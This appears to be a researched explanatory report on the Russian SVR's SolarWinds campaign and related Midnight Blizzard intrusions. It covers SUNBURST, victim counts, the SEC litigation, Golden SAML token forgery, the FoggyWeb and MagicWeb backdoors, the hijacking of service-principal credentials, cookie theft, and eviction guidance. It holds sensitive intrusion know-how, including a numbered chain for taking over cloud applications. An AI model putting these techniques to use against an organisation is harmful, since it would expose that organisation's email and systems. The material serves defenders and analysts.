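The intruders used SUNBURST to get in but did not rely on it for long. They preferred to use real employees' credentials, and they removed their backdoors once they had another way back in. In at least one case they used SUNBURST to install a program that FireEye called TEARDROP, which probably loaded a version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that security testers use to imitate intruders. They then moved from the victims' own networks to email in the cloud, in some cases by forging sign-in tokens. An organisation that deleted the tainted version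 of Orion might therefore still have had intruders in its mailboxes.

In June 2020 the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment. Later versions of Orion were clean, but customers who had installed the earlier ones still had the backdoor.

### Disclosure in December 2020

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December 2020, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. FireEye published its findings the next day. SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer support cases that might have been connected. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two security companies but had not found the cause.

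Reuters had meanwhile reported that the intruders were inside several American agencies, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Stubbs and Satter report that Russia denied any connection. On 13 December, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to shut down the affected versions of Orion. CISA's acting director, Wales (2021), told the US Senate in his written testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, that every agency that had reported using an affected version had shut it down within 72 hours.

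Defenders could now make some use of the intruders' method of choosing victims. FireEye and Microsoft, with the domain registrar GoDaddy, took control of the domain that SUNBURST contacted and used it to send the shutdown order to copies that were still running. This did not remove intruders who had already found another way to stay in, a task that CISA warned would be "highly complex and challenging". Organisations could also search their own DNS records for the coded names, some of which contained the name of the victim's network. A match proved that SUNBURST had run and contacted the domain, but the intruders might have done nothing more.

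### How many victims were there?

SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers could have downloaded a tainted version of its software. Many accounts misleadingly give this figure as the number of victims. In testimony, Wales distinguished "exposed" organisations, which received the malicious software, from "compromised" ones, where the intruders used the backdoor and moved further into the network.

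| Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| About 33,000 | Orion customers whom SolarWinds notified | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded a tainted version | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers whom the intruders hacked through SUNBURST | SolarWinds, May 2021 |
| Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Organisations compromised in the campaign | White House, February 2021 |

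The number in the top row comes from Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The count falls from 18,000 to fewer than 100 partly because some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others ran Orion on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact anyone. SolarWinds examined a sample of DNS data and concluded that, of the remaining customers, only a very small proportion had servers that communicated with the intruders' command server. If its estimate is right, the intruders pursued fewer than one in 180 of the organisations that downloaded the update.

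SolarWinds had an interest in a low number and was extrapolating from a sample, but the government's count is close to its figure. Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave figures of nine agencies and about 100 companies at a press conference on 17 February 2021, MeriTalk reported. Her total is slightly higher because it included victims of the wider campaign, some of whom had no connection with SolarWinds, while SolarWinds counted only its own customers whose systems the intruders had entered through SUNBURST.

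Neuberger also warned that the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises. Among the other 17,900 or so organisations, those that had installed the compromised update were harmed too. They had a Russian backdoor on an important server, and many had to spend time and money establishing that nobody had used it.

### Victims entered without SolarWinds software

Wales told the *Wall Street Journal* in late January 2021 that about 30 per cent of the government and private victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, according to Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021). If the same share held for the White House's later count, SUNBURST would account for about 75 victims, which is consistent with SolarWinds' estimate. This is only a rough check, because investigators were still finding victims between the two announcements.

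One of these victims was Malwarebytes, an American security company that did not use SolarWinds software. The intruders reached a limited set of its internal emails by another route, according to a news article reposted by Botgadget (2021). CISA told SecurityWeek that the intruders had used several other ways in, and that significant numbers of victims had no direct link to SolarWinds.

SUNBURST also cannot explain some of the earliest break-ins. Wales told the Senate that the government knew of victims whose Office 365 accounts the intruders had entered before the first tainted update went out. Nobody had yet established how they got in. He therefore described the intrusions as "a sustained cyber intrusion campaign and not simply a SolarWinds compromise". An organisation that had never bought Orion, or had stopped using it in 2019, could still have been a victim. The common name "SolarWinds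 hack" has probably led people to overestimate how much of the campaign depended on this one supplier.

Supply-chain compromise may nevertheless account for more of the campaign than that 70 per cent. Most of the private victims that CISA had confirmed were IT companies. Neuberger said that the intruders had breached a number of technology companies to reach other victims (Bing, 2021, *White House cyber adviser says it will take several months to investigate*). A customer of one of those companies could have been reached indirectly through SolarWinds, without having an Orion server of its own.

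### What did the intruders take?

At many of the confirmed victims, the intruders seem to have mainly sought sensitive but unclassified communications, chiefly email in Office 365. Wales's testimony described their objective this way, and it is what one would expect from the SVR. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that they had complete access to files and email from the nine agencies and about 100 companies. That access does not establish what they copied, and the government has not published a list.

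Reuters published the most specific public account of the government material in October 2021. According to ChannelE2E's summary, the intruders obtained information about American counter-intelligence investigations, policy on sanctions against Russians, and the country's response to COVID-19. The SVR could have learned from counter-intelligence files which of its activities the Americans had noticed, and an agency planning to expel spies or sanction officials would want to keep those plans from them.

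The intruders took material from SolarWinds itself. They assembled and moved files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products, but it could not determine exactly what was in them. Another file may have held customer data, including names, email and billing addresses, and encrypted login details. The intruders also read some employees' email.

At Microsoft, they got into the source code. The company announced on 31 December 2020 that an intruder had used an internal account to view it, as TechTarget records, and gave more detail when it closed its investigation in February. The first viewing took place in late November, only weeks before the campaign became public. In most of the repositories they reached, the intruders opened a few individual files that had come up in a search. From a small number they downloaded code, which Microsoft (2021) lists as belonging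 to:

- parts of Azure, its cloud platform, including some components for security and identity
- parts of Intune, which organisations use to manage employees' phones and laptops
- parts of Exchange, its email software.

The search terms suggested that the intruders were looking for passwords and keys that programmers might have left in the code. Microsoft checked current and past versions of the repositories and found no live credentials for its production systems. It also found no evidence that they had reached customer data or used Microsoft's systems to attack anyone else. The intruders kept trying to get back in until early January 2021, about three weeks after FireEye exposed the campaign.

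The stolen code could have been useful even without a password in it, because flaws in a system are easier to find when its code can be read. The code covered part of how Microsoft authenticates its customers, as iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code* notes, and the same intruders had been abusing sign-in systems throughout the campaign. Whether they found a flaw is not publicly known. Microsoft's account comes from its investigation of its own systems, though the company did volunteer details that were embarrassing to it.

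### What happened to SolarWinds?

SolarWinds disclosed the attack to investors on 14 December 2020. Its shares fell 25 per cent in two days and 35 per cent by the end of the month, according to TechRepublic's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and CISO With Fraud Related to 2020 Cyberattack*. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

Each of the nine government agencies had to complete a set of tasks to remove the intruders from its networks and then get an independent review of the work. Most had finished by 12 March 2021, and the rest were due to finish that month, according to an official in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). The American sanctions and expulsions followed in April.

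The longest dispute was over what SolarWinds had told its investors. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer, alleging fraud and internal control failures between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the disclosure of the attack (SEC, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, 2023). The SEC argued that SolarWinds had known about serious security weaknesses while telling the public that its practices were sound. It said it would have brought charges even if the attack had never happened. It also accused Brown of ignoring repeated warnings.

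The SEC's case alarmed security chiefs at other companies because part of the evidence came from internal messages and assessments in which SolarWinds staff had frankly described problems. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes their fear that if regulators could use such documents against the people who wrote them, staff would stop writing problems down and companies would become less secure. The SEC's side of the argument also has some force, because investors and customers cannot inspect a supplier's security themselves and depend on what the supplier tells them.

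In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case, including the charges over internal accounting controls and over the company's announcements after the attack. He let the SEC continue with its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website, published years before the attack became public, had been misleading. On 2 July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. On 20 November they instead filed an agreement to drop the case entirely. According to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), the filing did not address what might have changed since July. SolarWinds and Brown gave up any related claims against the SEC.

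The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same charges again. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, said the dismissal affirmed the company's position that its team had acted with integrity, which goes further than the agreement does. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the decision as an exercise of its discretion and said it did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The remaining claim never went to trial, so no court decided whether the security statement was misleading.

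In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, four technology companies breached in the campaign, agreed to pay the SEC a total of almost $7 million to settle charges that they had played down the intrusions. None admitted wrongdoing.

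## How can an intruder forge a sign-in that the cloud accepts?

Much of the email the SolarWinds intruders wanted was in Microsoft's cloud, outside the networks they had breached, and protected by passwords and MFA. At some organisations, they reached it by stealing the key that the victim's own identity provider used to sign its sign-in tokens. They could then forge tokens in any user's name, and the cloud accepted them. The security company CyberArk had named this technique Golden SAML three years earlier.

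### A genuine sign-in and a forged one

Golden SAML works against organisations that use federation and so run their own identity server, often Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). To set up federation, an organisation gives the cloud service a public key that matches the server's private signing key. After that, the service and the server do not need to contact each other, because the user's browser carries messages between them. Slides from a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference describe the key pair as the only "glue" between the two.

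| Stage | Genuine sign-in | Forged sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | The identity server checks the user's password and second factor | Nobody checks anything |
| Writing the token | The server enters the user's name, permissions, an expiry time and a record that the user passed MFA | The intruder enters any name, permissions and expiry time, and a record that the user passed MFA |
| Signing | The server signs with its private key | The intruder signs with a copy of the same key |
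| The cloud's check | The signature matches the public key and the token is in date | The signature matches the public key and the token is in date |
| Result | The user is signed in | The intruder is signed in as the user |

The check in the fourth row gives the same result for both tokens. A signature proves that whoever made it had the private key, and the cloud service is designed on the assumption that only the identity server has it. With the key, an intruder can make the token on their own computer, with no connection to the victim's network, and doesn't have to break any encryption or find a fault in the cloud service.

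MFA fails for the same reason. The forger includes a statement in the token that the user has passed it. *Golden SAML Revisited* (Reiner, 2020) points out, however, that a forged token doesn't get the intruder past an MFA check that the cloud service runs itself after receiving the token.

With a single key, an intruder can gain access to many services. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector* (2020) mentions email, file storage, business analysis, time cards and travel bookings among the services that companies connect to AD FS. These services need not be Microsoft's. The intruder can also impersonate a user who would normally do what the intruder plans to do, so that the activity looks routine.

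Changing passwords does not stop an intruder who can forge sign-ins. The organisation has to replace the signing key and get every connected service to trust the new one, which is harder than resetting a password. Reiner observed that organisations change these keys far less often than passwords, so a stolen key may work for a long time. The cloud's audit log records a forged sign-in as an ordinary federated one, but defenders can sometimes spot it by checking whether the identity server has a matching record.

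### From a blog post to the SolarWinds campaign

In *Golden SAML*, which CyberArk published in November 2017, Reiner (2017) named the technique after the "golden ticket", an older way of forging the passes that computers use inside a Windows network. He demonstrated it against Amazon's cloud and released a tool to carry it out. He wrote that it was not a vulnerability in SAML, AD FS or Amazon's service, because an intruder first needed extensive access to the victim's systems. But he expected intruders to target identity servers, and recommended that organisations watch access to them closely and replace their signing keys regularly.

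The report attracted little attention. According to the American investigative news organisation ProPublica, CyberArk had mentioned the idea beforehand in a private chat group of about ten security researchers, at least one of them from Microsoft, and the others saw little cause for concern. In March 2019, two Mandiant researchers showed a conference in Germany how intruders could get from AD FS into an organisation's cloud accounts, and also released their tools.

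Microsoft described the intruders' use of forged tokens on 13 December 2020, the day FireEye published its findings on SUNBURST. In some cases, Microsoft established that the intruders had taken the signing key using common tools and administrator access to the federation server. In others, it couldn't determine how they got the key. Many of the people whose email they then read were senior IT and security staff, who would have been discussing any investigation.

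CyberArk first saw Golden SAML used in a real intrusion in the SolarWinds case, but that was probably not its first use. Vumetric's *NSA warns of hackers forging cloud authentication information* (2020) reports that the techniques in an NSA advisory that December had been in use since at least 2017. SolarWinds is better described as the first known large-scale use, though forged tokens played a part in only some of the intrusions. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they were relevant in 15 per cent of the cases, or about nine of the 60 affected customers Microsoft had identified. In most of the intrusions the hackers relied on stolen passwords and other credentials.

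Smith's figure covers only activity in Microsoft's own cloud, which was all the company could see, and he acknowledged that there were other victims. Even a small number of cases could include important targets. ProPublica reported that the hackers used the weakness against the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and the National Institutes of Health. They also used it to get into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts, including those of its most senior officials.

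### Adding an identity provider

The intruders could forge tokens without the victim's signing key. A tenant's settings list the identity providers it trusts, and an administrator can change that list. Microsoft saw the intruders add new federation trusts to victims' tenants, or alter existing ones, so that the cloud would accept tokens signed with the intruders' own certificates. The NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes intruders who set up "their own fake SSO [single sign-on] system".

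To make this change, an intruder must already have administrator rights in the cloud tenant. They might get these rights with a stolen password or a token forged in an administrator's name. The rights already allow almost anything, but the password may change and the token will expire. The added trust lets the intruder sign in as other people until somebody removes it.

This method is easier to discover than copying a key because it leaves an extra or altered entry in the tenant's settings, but an organisation has to know to look there. If it replaced the signing key on its own server but left the intruders' certificate in those settings, the forged tokens would still work.

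### FoggyWeb and MagicWeb

After SolarWinds, many organisations knew that they might need to replace their signing keys. Midnight Blizzard next used malware well suited to that situation. Microsoft's *GoldMax, GoldFinder, and Sibot* (2021) describes FoggyWeb, a backdoor for AD FS servers that the company had seen in use since April 2021. The hackers needed administrator access to the server to install it.

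FoggyWeb ran inside the AD FS program, so it had the same access to the server's secrets as AD FS itself. It waited for particular web requests that looked like ordinary traffic, then could respond by sending out the server's configuration, its signing certificate with the private key, and its certificate for decrypting tokens. It could also install other malware. Because it stayed on the server, it could presumably have sent out a new signing key too, so replacing the key without first cleaning the server would have achieved little.

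A year later the group no longer needed to steal the key. Microsoft (2022) reported finding MagicWeb, an altered copy of a file that AD FS normally loads when it starts. The intruders had again obtained administrator access first. They changed the file on the victim's server, not at Microsoft, so this was not a supply-chain compromise.

AD FS can accept a digital certificate as proof of a user's identity, as it does with some smart cards. MagicWeb checked a visitor's certificate for a hidden marker. If it found one, the server skipped its usual checks, including MFA, and approved the sign-in for whichever user the visitor had named. Microsoft examined one certificate that the altered server had accepted even though its signature was invalid.

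In Golden SAML, the intruder forges a token with a stolen key, whereas with MagicWeb the organisation's own server issued the token to someone who hadn't proved who they were. Some of the usual remedies are much weaker against MagicWeb. Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device designed to use a key without letting anyone copy it, helps prevent theft, but an altered server can still use the device to sign tokens. Replacing the signing key wouldn't shut the intruders out either, because the altered server would use the new one.

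Microsoft thought the hackers had probably installed MagicWeb during a continuing intrusion, possibly to keep their access while the victim was trying to remove them. Microsoft later recounted that its incident responders were investigating how someone had impersonated the customer's users when irregularities in the certificates led them to the altered file. Other organisations could search for a replaced file because it would lack the Microsoft signature that the original carried. The hidden marker was probably different for each victim, so searching for this victim's marker would have been of little use elsewhere.

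Microsoft described MagicWeb as highly targeted and did not say how many organisations it had affected. The public evidence comes from one investigation.

### Was the weakness Microsoft's responsibility?

In June 2024 ProPublica reported that a Microsoft employee, Andrew Harris, had spent years trying to get the company to deal with the weakness. Harris had worked on cybersecurity for the Defense Department before joining Microsoft in 2014. He found the problem while investigating how intruders had entered an American technology company's cloud in 2016 and left little trace.

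By his account, he took it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported weaknesses the company will fix. The centre declined to act, and its staff argued that an intruder would first have to get into a customer's own server, which was the "security boundary". They did not count the later move to the cloud as crossing another one. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time. One of them, Nate Warfield, said that by 2017 the ambiguity had become the "butt of jokes", and several prominent security researchers who dealt with the centre made T-shirts and stickers about it.

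Harris then suggested a stopgap to the team responsible for Microsoft's sign-in products, which was to have customers turn off the feature that let staff sign in once to use both their organisation's servers and the cloud. Harris says a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers and that the change would cause particular trouble for the federal government. Federal rules required employees to sign in with smart cards, which would not have worked for the cloud without the feature. Harris says the manager called the choice "a business decision, not a technical one", and he recalls being told that the proposal could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract and remove an advantage it had over Okta, a rival seller of sign-in systems.

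Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. Its spokesperson said the company's assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". Smith appeared before a House committee on the day the article was published, and several members asked him about it. He said he hadn't read it and couldn't comment, according to The Record.

Microsoft has good support for its view that this was not a flaw in its product. CyberArk, which had good reason to make its discovery sound serious, had said that it wasn't a vulnerability. The NSA likewise wrote that the techniques alone did not amount to vulnerabilities in the design of federated identity, SAML or the services involved. Any system of this kind has to trust whoever holds the signing key. The problem also extended beyond Microsoft's software. The NSA's *Russian State-Sponsored Actors Exploiting Vulnerability in VMware®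 Workspace ONE Access* (2020) describes intruders using a newly discovered flaw in VMware's identity servers to get in and forge tokens.

But the "security boundary" argument leaves out how much more an intruder could reach because of federation. Someone who took over a company's own AD FS server could also get into its cloud services, bypassing MFA. Microsoft had told customers that the cloud was the safest place for their most valuable data, but for those using AD FS, it was only as safe as a server they had to protect themselves. Microsoft had good reason to warn them about this, whether or not it had anything to patch.

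Customers had some information, since CyberArk's description was public from November 2017. But a blog post that also advertises CyberArk's own security product is a poor substitute for a warning from the software's maker, and Microsoft made no public comment on it at the time. Smith later told Congress that the company's researchers had reviewed it and decided to focus on other priorities. At least one customer, the New York Police Department, acted when it heard about the problem. Harris told a senior IT official there, who agreed to turn off the feature and confirmed the meeting to ProPublica.

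In Microsoft's defence, Smith told the Senate hearing that an organisation would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage if it had moved sign-in to the cloud, secured its devices, used MFA, limited each person's access and run modern anti-malware software. This is partly persuasive, because limiting administrators' access makes the signing key harder to steal, and an organisation that no longer relies on its own server has no key there to lose. MFA can help stop intruders from taking over an administrator's account, but it does little against someone who can forge the record that it took place. Smith was also listing these precautions after the event, and customers might have taken them sooner if they had known what a stolen key could do.

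Harris's account of Microsoft's motives is harder to check because it depends heavily on his memory of private conversations. He also now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. At the Senate hearing, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had blamed "architectural limitations" in AD FS. Three people who worked with Harris did tell ProPublica, anonymously, that they remembered him complaining at the time about the product team's refusal to act. The managers he named did not return ProPublica's calls.

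Soon after the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the same single sign-on feature, which lends some weight to his complaint. The advice shows that the stopgap was possible for at least some customers, and Microsoft could have offered it to them earlier without forcing it on the whole federal government. It doesn't prove that the earlier decision was unreasonable, because the risk was much more obvious by the time Microsoft changed its advice.

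An earlier warning could have made the intrusions harder to carry out and easier to notice at the agencies where forging mattered, but it would not have stopped the whole campaign. By Smith's count, about 85 per cent of the cases Microsoft knew of did not involve Golden SAML, and hackers who could not forge sign-ins might have used stolen passwords instead. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a broader criticism in an NDTV report, saying that cloud companies had perhaps done too little about unlikely but very damaging failures in the systems their security depends on.

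### Have organisations left their own federation servers?

Microsoft has been urging customers to move sign-in from AD FS to its cloud identity provider, now called Entra ID. In 2022 it began offering the long-term alternative that Harris says the product manager promised him in 2017. Once an organisation makes the move, Microsoft holds the signing keys for its cloud sign-ins, so someone who breaks into the organisation's network can't steal one there.

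There seems to be no published count of how many organisations have moved, but many evidently have not. In *The ‘Ghost’ in the Database*, a Mandiant report, Mathew (2026) calls Golden SAML one of the most effective ways to forge sign-ins in Microsoft's systems, nearly nine years after CyberArk described it. Mandiant's staff, imitating intruders at a client's request, recovered the active signing key from an AD FS server and forged a token for an administrator with the highest privileges, which Entra ID accepted. The server was set up to have its keys replaced by hand, which Mandiant says is common in large organisations. The test shows that the cloud still accepted a well-made forgery in 2026, but not how many other organisations are exposed.

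Mandiant recommends keeping the signing key in a hardware security module and guarding the AD FS server as closely as the machines that control the whole Windows network. Moving away from AD FS federation eliminates this route.

Forged tokens are still a risk when an organisation uses Entra ID to sign its staff in to other companies' applications, such as the sales software Salesforce, because those applications also trust a signing key. Semperis (2024), a security company, announced in February that its researchers had found a technique, which they named Silver SAML, to forge tokens for such applications. It can work even where an organisation has taken the recommended precautions against Golden SAML, according to an article reposted by Vulners. The forger still needs the relevant key. Semperis presented the technique as a research finding, not as something it had found in a break-in.

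In the known case of forgery with a cloud provider's own key, a Chinese group, not the SVR, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read customers' email in 2023. An organisation that gives up its own sign-in server has one less secret to protect, but it then depends on how well Microsoft protects keys that many other customers also rely on.

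## How can an application give an intruder lasting access to a company's cloud?

An intruder with administrator rights in a cloud tenant can keep their access without forging sign-ins by adding their own credential to one of the tenant's applications and then signing in as that application. The SVR's hackers did this during the SolarWinds campaign. Sophos' *Abusing Azure application credentials to attack supply chains* quotes the NSA as saying that they began by using a compromised administrator account to assign credentials to service principals.

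An application can give an intruder lasting access because it signs in without a person, so there is no MFA prompt and no employee gets an alert about a sign-in from another country. The application's secret also stays the same when the company makes all its staff choose new passwords. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), written after the group had used applications to read email at Microsoft, notes that intruders can keep this access even if they lose the account they started with. However, they first need an account with enough rights to change the application.

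### One user's files or everybody's

How much an intruder can access depends on whether the application holds delegated permissions, which let it act on behalf of a signed-in user, or application permissions, which let it act on its own. In Microsoft's example, a delegated permission to read all files covers only the files that user can open, while the application version covers every file in the tenant.

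Even a simple task can require a broad permission. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* gives the example of Alice, an employee who wants a script to email her team whenever a new document appears in a folder. Nobody will be there to sign in when the script runs, so an administrator gives it permission to send mail. Unless the administrator also limits it to particular mailboxes, the script can send mail as anyone in the company.

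An intruder who takes over such an application may not need any new permission, because an administrator has already approved what it can do, and the application need not be in use. Malwarebytes (2021), the security company that the SolarWinds intruders reached without SolarWinds software, traced the theft of its internal emails to a dormant email protection product in its Office 365 tenant. The intruders added a certificate to the product's service principal and used it to request emails. Malwarebytes learned of the application's suspicious activity from Microsoft on 15 December 2020. It does not explain how the intruders got the rights to add the certificate.

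The general idea was already public, as with Golden SAML. Malwarebytes noted that a security researcher had shown in 2019 how someone could gain extra rights in Microsoft's cloud by assigning credentials to applications.

### A secret valid for more than ten years

At another company, the intruders used StaffHub, a Microsoft tool for planning staff shifts whose service principal came built into the tenant. They gave it a new secret that would remain valid for more than a decade, according to CrowdStrike's *Early Bird Catches the Wormhole*, published in January 2022. CrowdStrike, which calls the wider campaign StellarParticle, did not name the victim.

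The intruders were already inside the company's network. They connected to its Office 365 tenant from one of its servers, using a different account from the one they had used to access that server. They requested lists of users, administrator roles, service principals and existing credentials, then added the secret.

Microsoft's administration software had kept a plain text log of these commands on the server. The log recorded the account, the commands and the number of results, but not the results themselves. One entry showed that somebody had added a credential to a service principal. The investigators exported the details of every application's secrets and certificates from the tenant and used the time of that entry to find the new secret on StaffHub.

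CrowdStrike thought the secret would have let the intruders read all the company's mail and shared files, create accounts, and make any account an administrator. Part of this is inference, because CrowdStrike found no Microsoft documentation of StaffHub's original permissions and relied on outside research for those covering mail and files. CrowdStrike does not report that the intruders used this secret to read anything.

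Nobody at the company noticed the change. StaffHub's original credential still worked, so the change would not have broken anything, and an administrator looking through the list of applications would have seen a familiar Microsoft product. The company's sign-in rules required MFA from employees but did not then cover service principals.

Old records were also scarce. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* warned that Microsoft kept audit records for only 90 days under its standard licences. A customer who paid for a higher licence could keep them for a year, but upgrading did not restore records already lost. Companies also needed a premium licence to send records of service principals' sign-ins to a separate system for storage.

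The secret stayed valid for much longer than the logs were kept, and anyone who exported the tenant's settings could see its expiry date. CISA advised defenders to investigate tokens with unusually long validity periods, and applying the same check to secrets would have identified this one.

### Using one application to take over another

The intruders also used chains of applications. In one that CrowdStrike reconstructed, they:

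1. used a compromised administrator account to create a service principal with a bland name, and gave it administrator rights over the company's tenant
2. added a credential to it, so that they could sign in without any user's account
3. used it to add a credential to a second service principal, which the company had created and which could read every user's mail
4. signed in as the second service principal and read several people's email.

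After the second step, closing the compromised administrator account would not have shut the intruders out. The audit log recorded the takeover in the third step as a single event, the addition of a credential. A programmer routinely replacing an expiring secret can produce the same entry. In some cases, CISA saw the intruders create a temporary application, use it to change another one and then delete it, possibly to make their activity harder to trace.

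CrowdStrike could identify the exact emails the intruders had opened because most of the company's users had a premium licence that recorded access to individual messages. A company with cheaper licences might have learned that somebody had taken over the application, but not which emails they had read.

Some changes left no entry in the audit log. The intruders repeatedly gave accounts they controlled a role that lets its holder act as any user in the tenant. Microsoft says the role has legitimate uses, such as letting video conferencing systems work with people's mailboxes. CrowdStrike found the abuse by exporting the tenant's settings, which showed that several holders of the role were ordinary users, not services.

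### Stolen cookies and company wikis

Every organisation in these investigations required MFA for all its Office 365 user accounts, but the intruders got past it with cookies stolen from employees' Chrome browsers. They used administrator accounts inside the network to reach the computers of chosen employees, copied the browser's files and the data needed to decrypt them, and loaded the cookies into another browser session.

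A stolen cookie might work for only a day after the employee last answered a prompt, much less than the life of the StaffHub secret. But a day in an administrator's session would give an intruder plenty of time to add a credential to an application.

The intruders removed the browser extension they had used to load the cookies, but CrowdStrike's security software had recorded its installation. Windows had also recorded the folders they opened, which showed them going to the same browser files on one employee's computer after another. In other cases they took over the session of an employee who had locked the screen without signing out, and exported all the passwords saved in the browser. They then deleted their own entries from the browsing history and left the employee's in place.

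The intruders also read the victims' internal wikis, where staff keep working notes and instructions. They looked at product designs, descriptions of vulnerabilities, development schedules and the names of contacts, some of whom they later targeted. They didn't need an administrator's account to read these pages, because ordinary employees could open them. CrowdStrike had seen intruders read wikis this way only in the StellarParticle investigations. It reconstructed the activity mainly from traces on the computers the intruders had used. Because the intruders habitually cleared browser data, they may have read more than CrowdStrike could show.

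Notes on a product's design and weaknesses could help an intelligence service break into the systems of the company's customers. CrowdStrike does not describe the group using them that way.

### Mimecast's connection to its customers' mail

In the Mimecast case, the credential that the intruders stole belonged to a supplier. Mimecast sells email security and also archives its customers' mail. Some of its products connected to customers' mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud and identified themselves with a certificate that Mimecast had issued. Anyone with a usable copy of the certificate could make the same connection, so by breaking into one company the intruders gained a way into the mail of others. (The group has also exploited the administrator rights that resellers hold over their customers' tenants.)

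Mimecast (2021) found that the intruders had entered its network through SUNBURST and then moved to a group of production servers. In January 2021 Microsoft told the company that the intruders had used the certificate to connect to the tenants of a "low single-digit number" of customers. The connections came from internet addresses that didn't belong to Mimecast. Those addresses may well have given the intruders away, since the certificate itself was genuine.

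Mimecast asked every customer who used the certificate to switch to a new one, not only the few whose tenants the intruders had entered. Microsoft disabled the old certificate after most of them had switched. Disabling it sooner would presumably have cut off the customers who had not yet switched, but the delay left a stolen credential valid. Mimecast relied on Microsoft to check that nobody was misusing it.

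The intruders had also accessed encrypted credentials that customers in the United States and Britain had created to connect Mimecast to their mail systems and staff directories. In its *Important Security Update* of 26 January 2021, Mimecast advised those customers to reset the credentials, although it did not know of anyone decrypting or misusing them.

Mimecast found no evidence that the intruders had read email it held for its customers, but that finding does not cover mail in the customers' own Microsoft tenants, which the certificate gave access to. NYU's *Mimecast Limited*, a record of the settled SEC case of October 2024, quotes the regulator as saying that Mimecast had negligently made materially misleading statements to investors, which is another reason for caution about the company's account.

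### Removing an intruder who signs in as a program

Closing the user account an intruder used to get in does not remove credentials they have added elsewhere. Several other obvious remedies are also incomplete.

| What the company does | What the intruder may still have |
|---|---|
| Resets a compromised administrator's password | Secrets already added to applications |
| Closes the administrator's account | Applications created from that account, with their permissions |
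| Removes one added secret | A token already issued, and secrets on other applications |
| Deletes a malicious application | Passwords and keys that the application could read |

Responders therefore have to review every application in the tenant. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told federal agencies to check whether each application's rights and credentials were as intended and still necessary. That requires someone who knows what the application is for, and Microsoft's *Compromised and malicious applications investigation* includes instructions for finding its owner. An application that the company stopped using years ago may no longer have one.

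If the application is legitimate, the company can remove the intruder's secret and keep it running. If the intruder created the application, CISA's *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* recommends deleting it permanently so that no one can restore it. CISA also tells responders to replace any stored secrets the application could read, starting with those it is known to have retrieved.

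These measures will not last if the intruders still control an administrator's account, because they can add another secret. They may also be reading the emails in which staff discuss how to remove them. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020) therefore puts secure communications first, before the technical work.

Some of CrowdStrike's clients reset every password in the organisation, but the intruders were back soon afterwards. Administrators had reset their passwords to the ones they already had, which Windows allowed because its rule against reuse applied only when people changed a password in the ordinary way. At another victim, the intruders returned after their removal by finding an account whose password they knew and which had no MFA yet, then setting up MFA themselves when the system prompted them to.

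CISA warned that once intruders had administrator-level credentials, fixing individual accounts or servers would probably not get them out. It told agencies in that position to treat their whole identity system as compromised. Its removal plan required them to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. In many cases, CISA considered a complete rebuild the safest option.

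## How did a test account lead to Microsoft's executive email and source code?

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that Midnight Blizzard had broken into its email. The group had guessed the password of an old test account, then used a forgotten test application to reach the tenant that holds Microsoft employees' mailboxes. It copied messages belonging to some of the company's leaders and used information from those messages to get into source code and internal systems.

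Microsoft (2024) announced the breach on 19 January, a week after discovering it, but did not explain how a test account could lead to executives' email. Microsoft explained most of this in a technical post six days later.

### From the test tenant to the corporate tenant

Software companies often keep separate tenants where staff can test things away from real email and documents. The intruders started with one of these in late November 2023. They limited their password spraying to a small number of accounts and a few attempts because sign-in systems block an account or raise an alarm after too many failures.

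One of the guesses worked, and the account did not have MFA. Microsoft acknowledged that its rules would have required MFA if the same team had set up the tenant in 2024, but it evidently had not applied those rules to this older tenant. Such gaps were common. In Practical 365's *Corporate Email Accounts Penetrated and Data Exfiltrated*, Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's products, recalls a 2022 talk in which Alex Weinert, a Microsoft vice-president, said that many test tenants lacked MFA. Only about 34 per cent of administrator accounts had it at the time.

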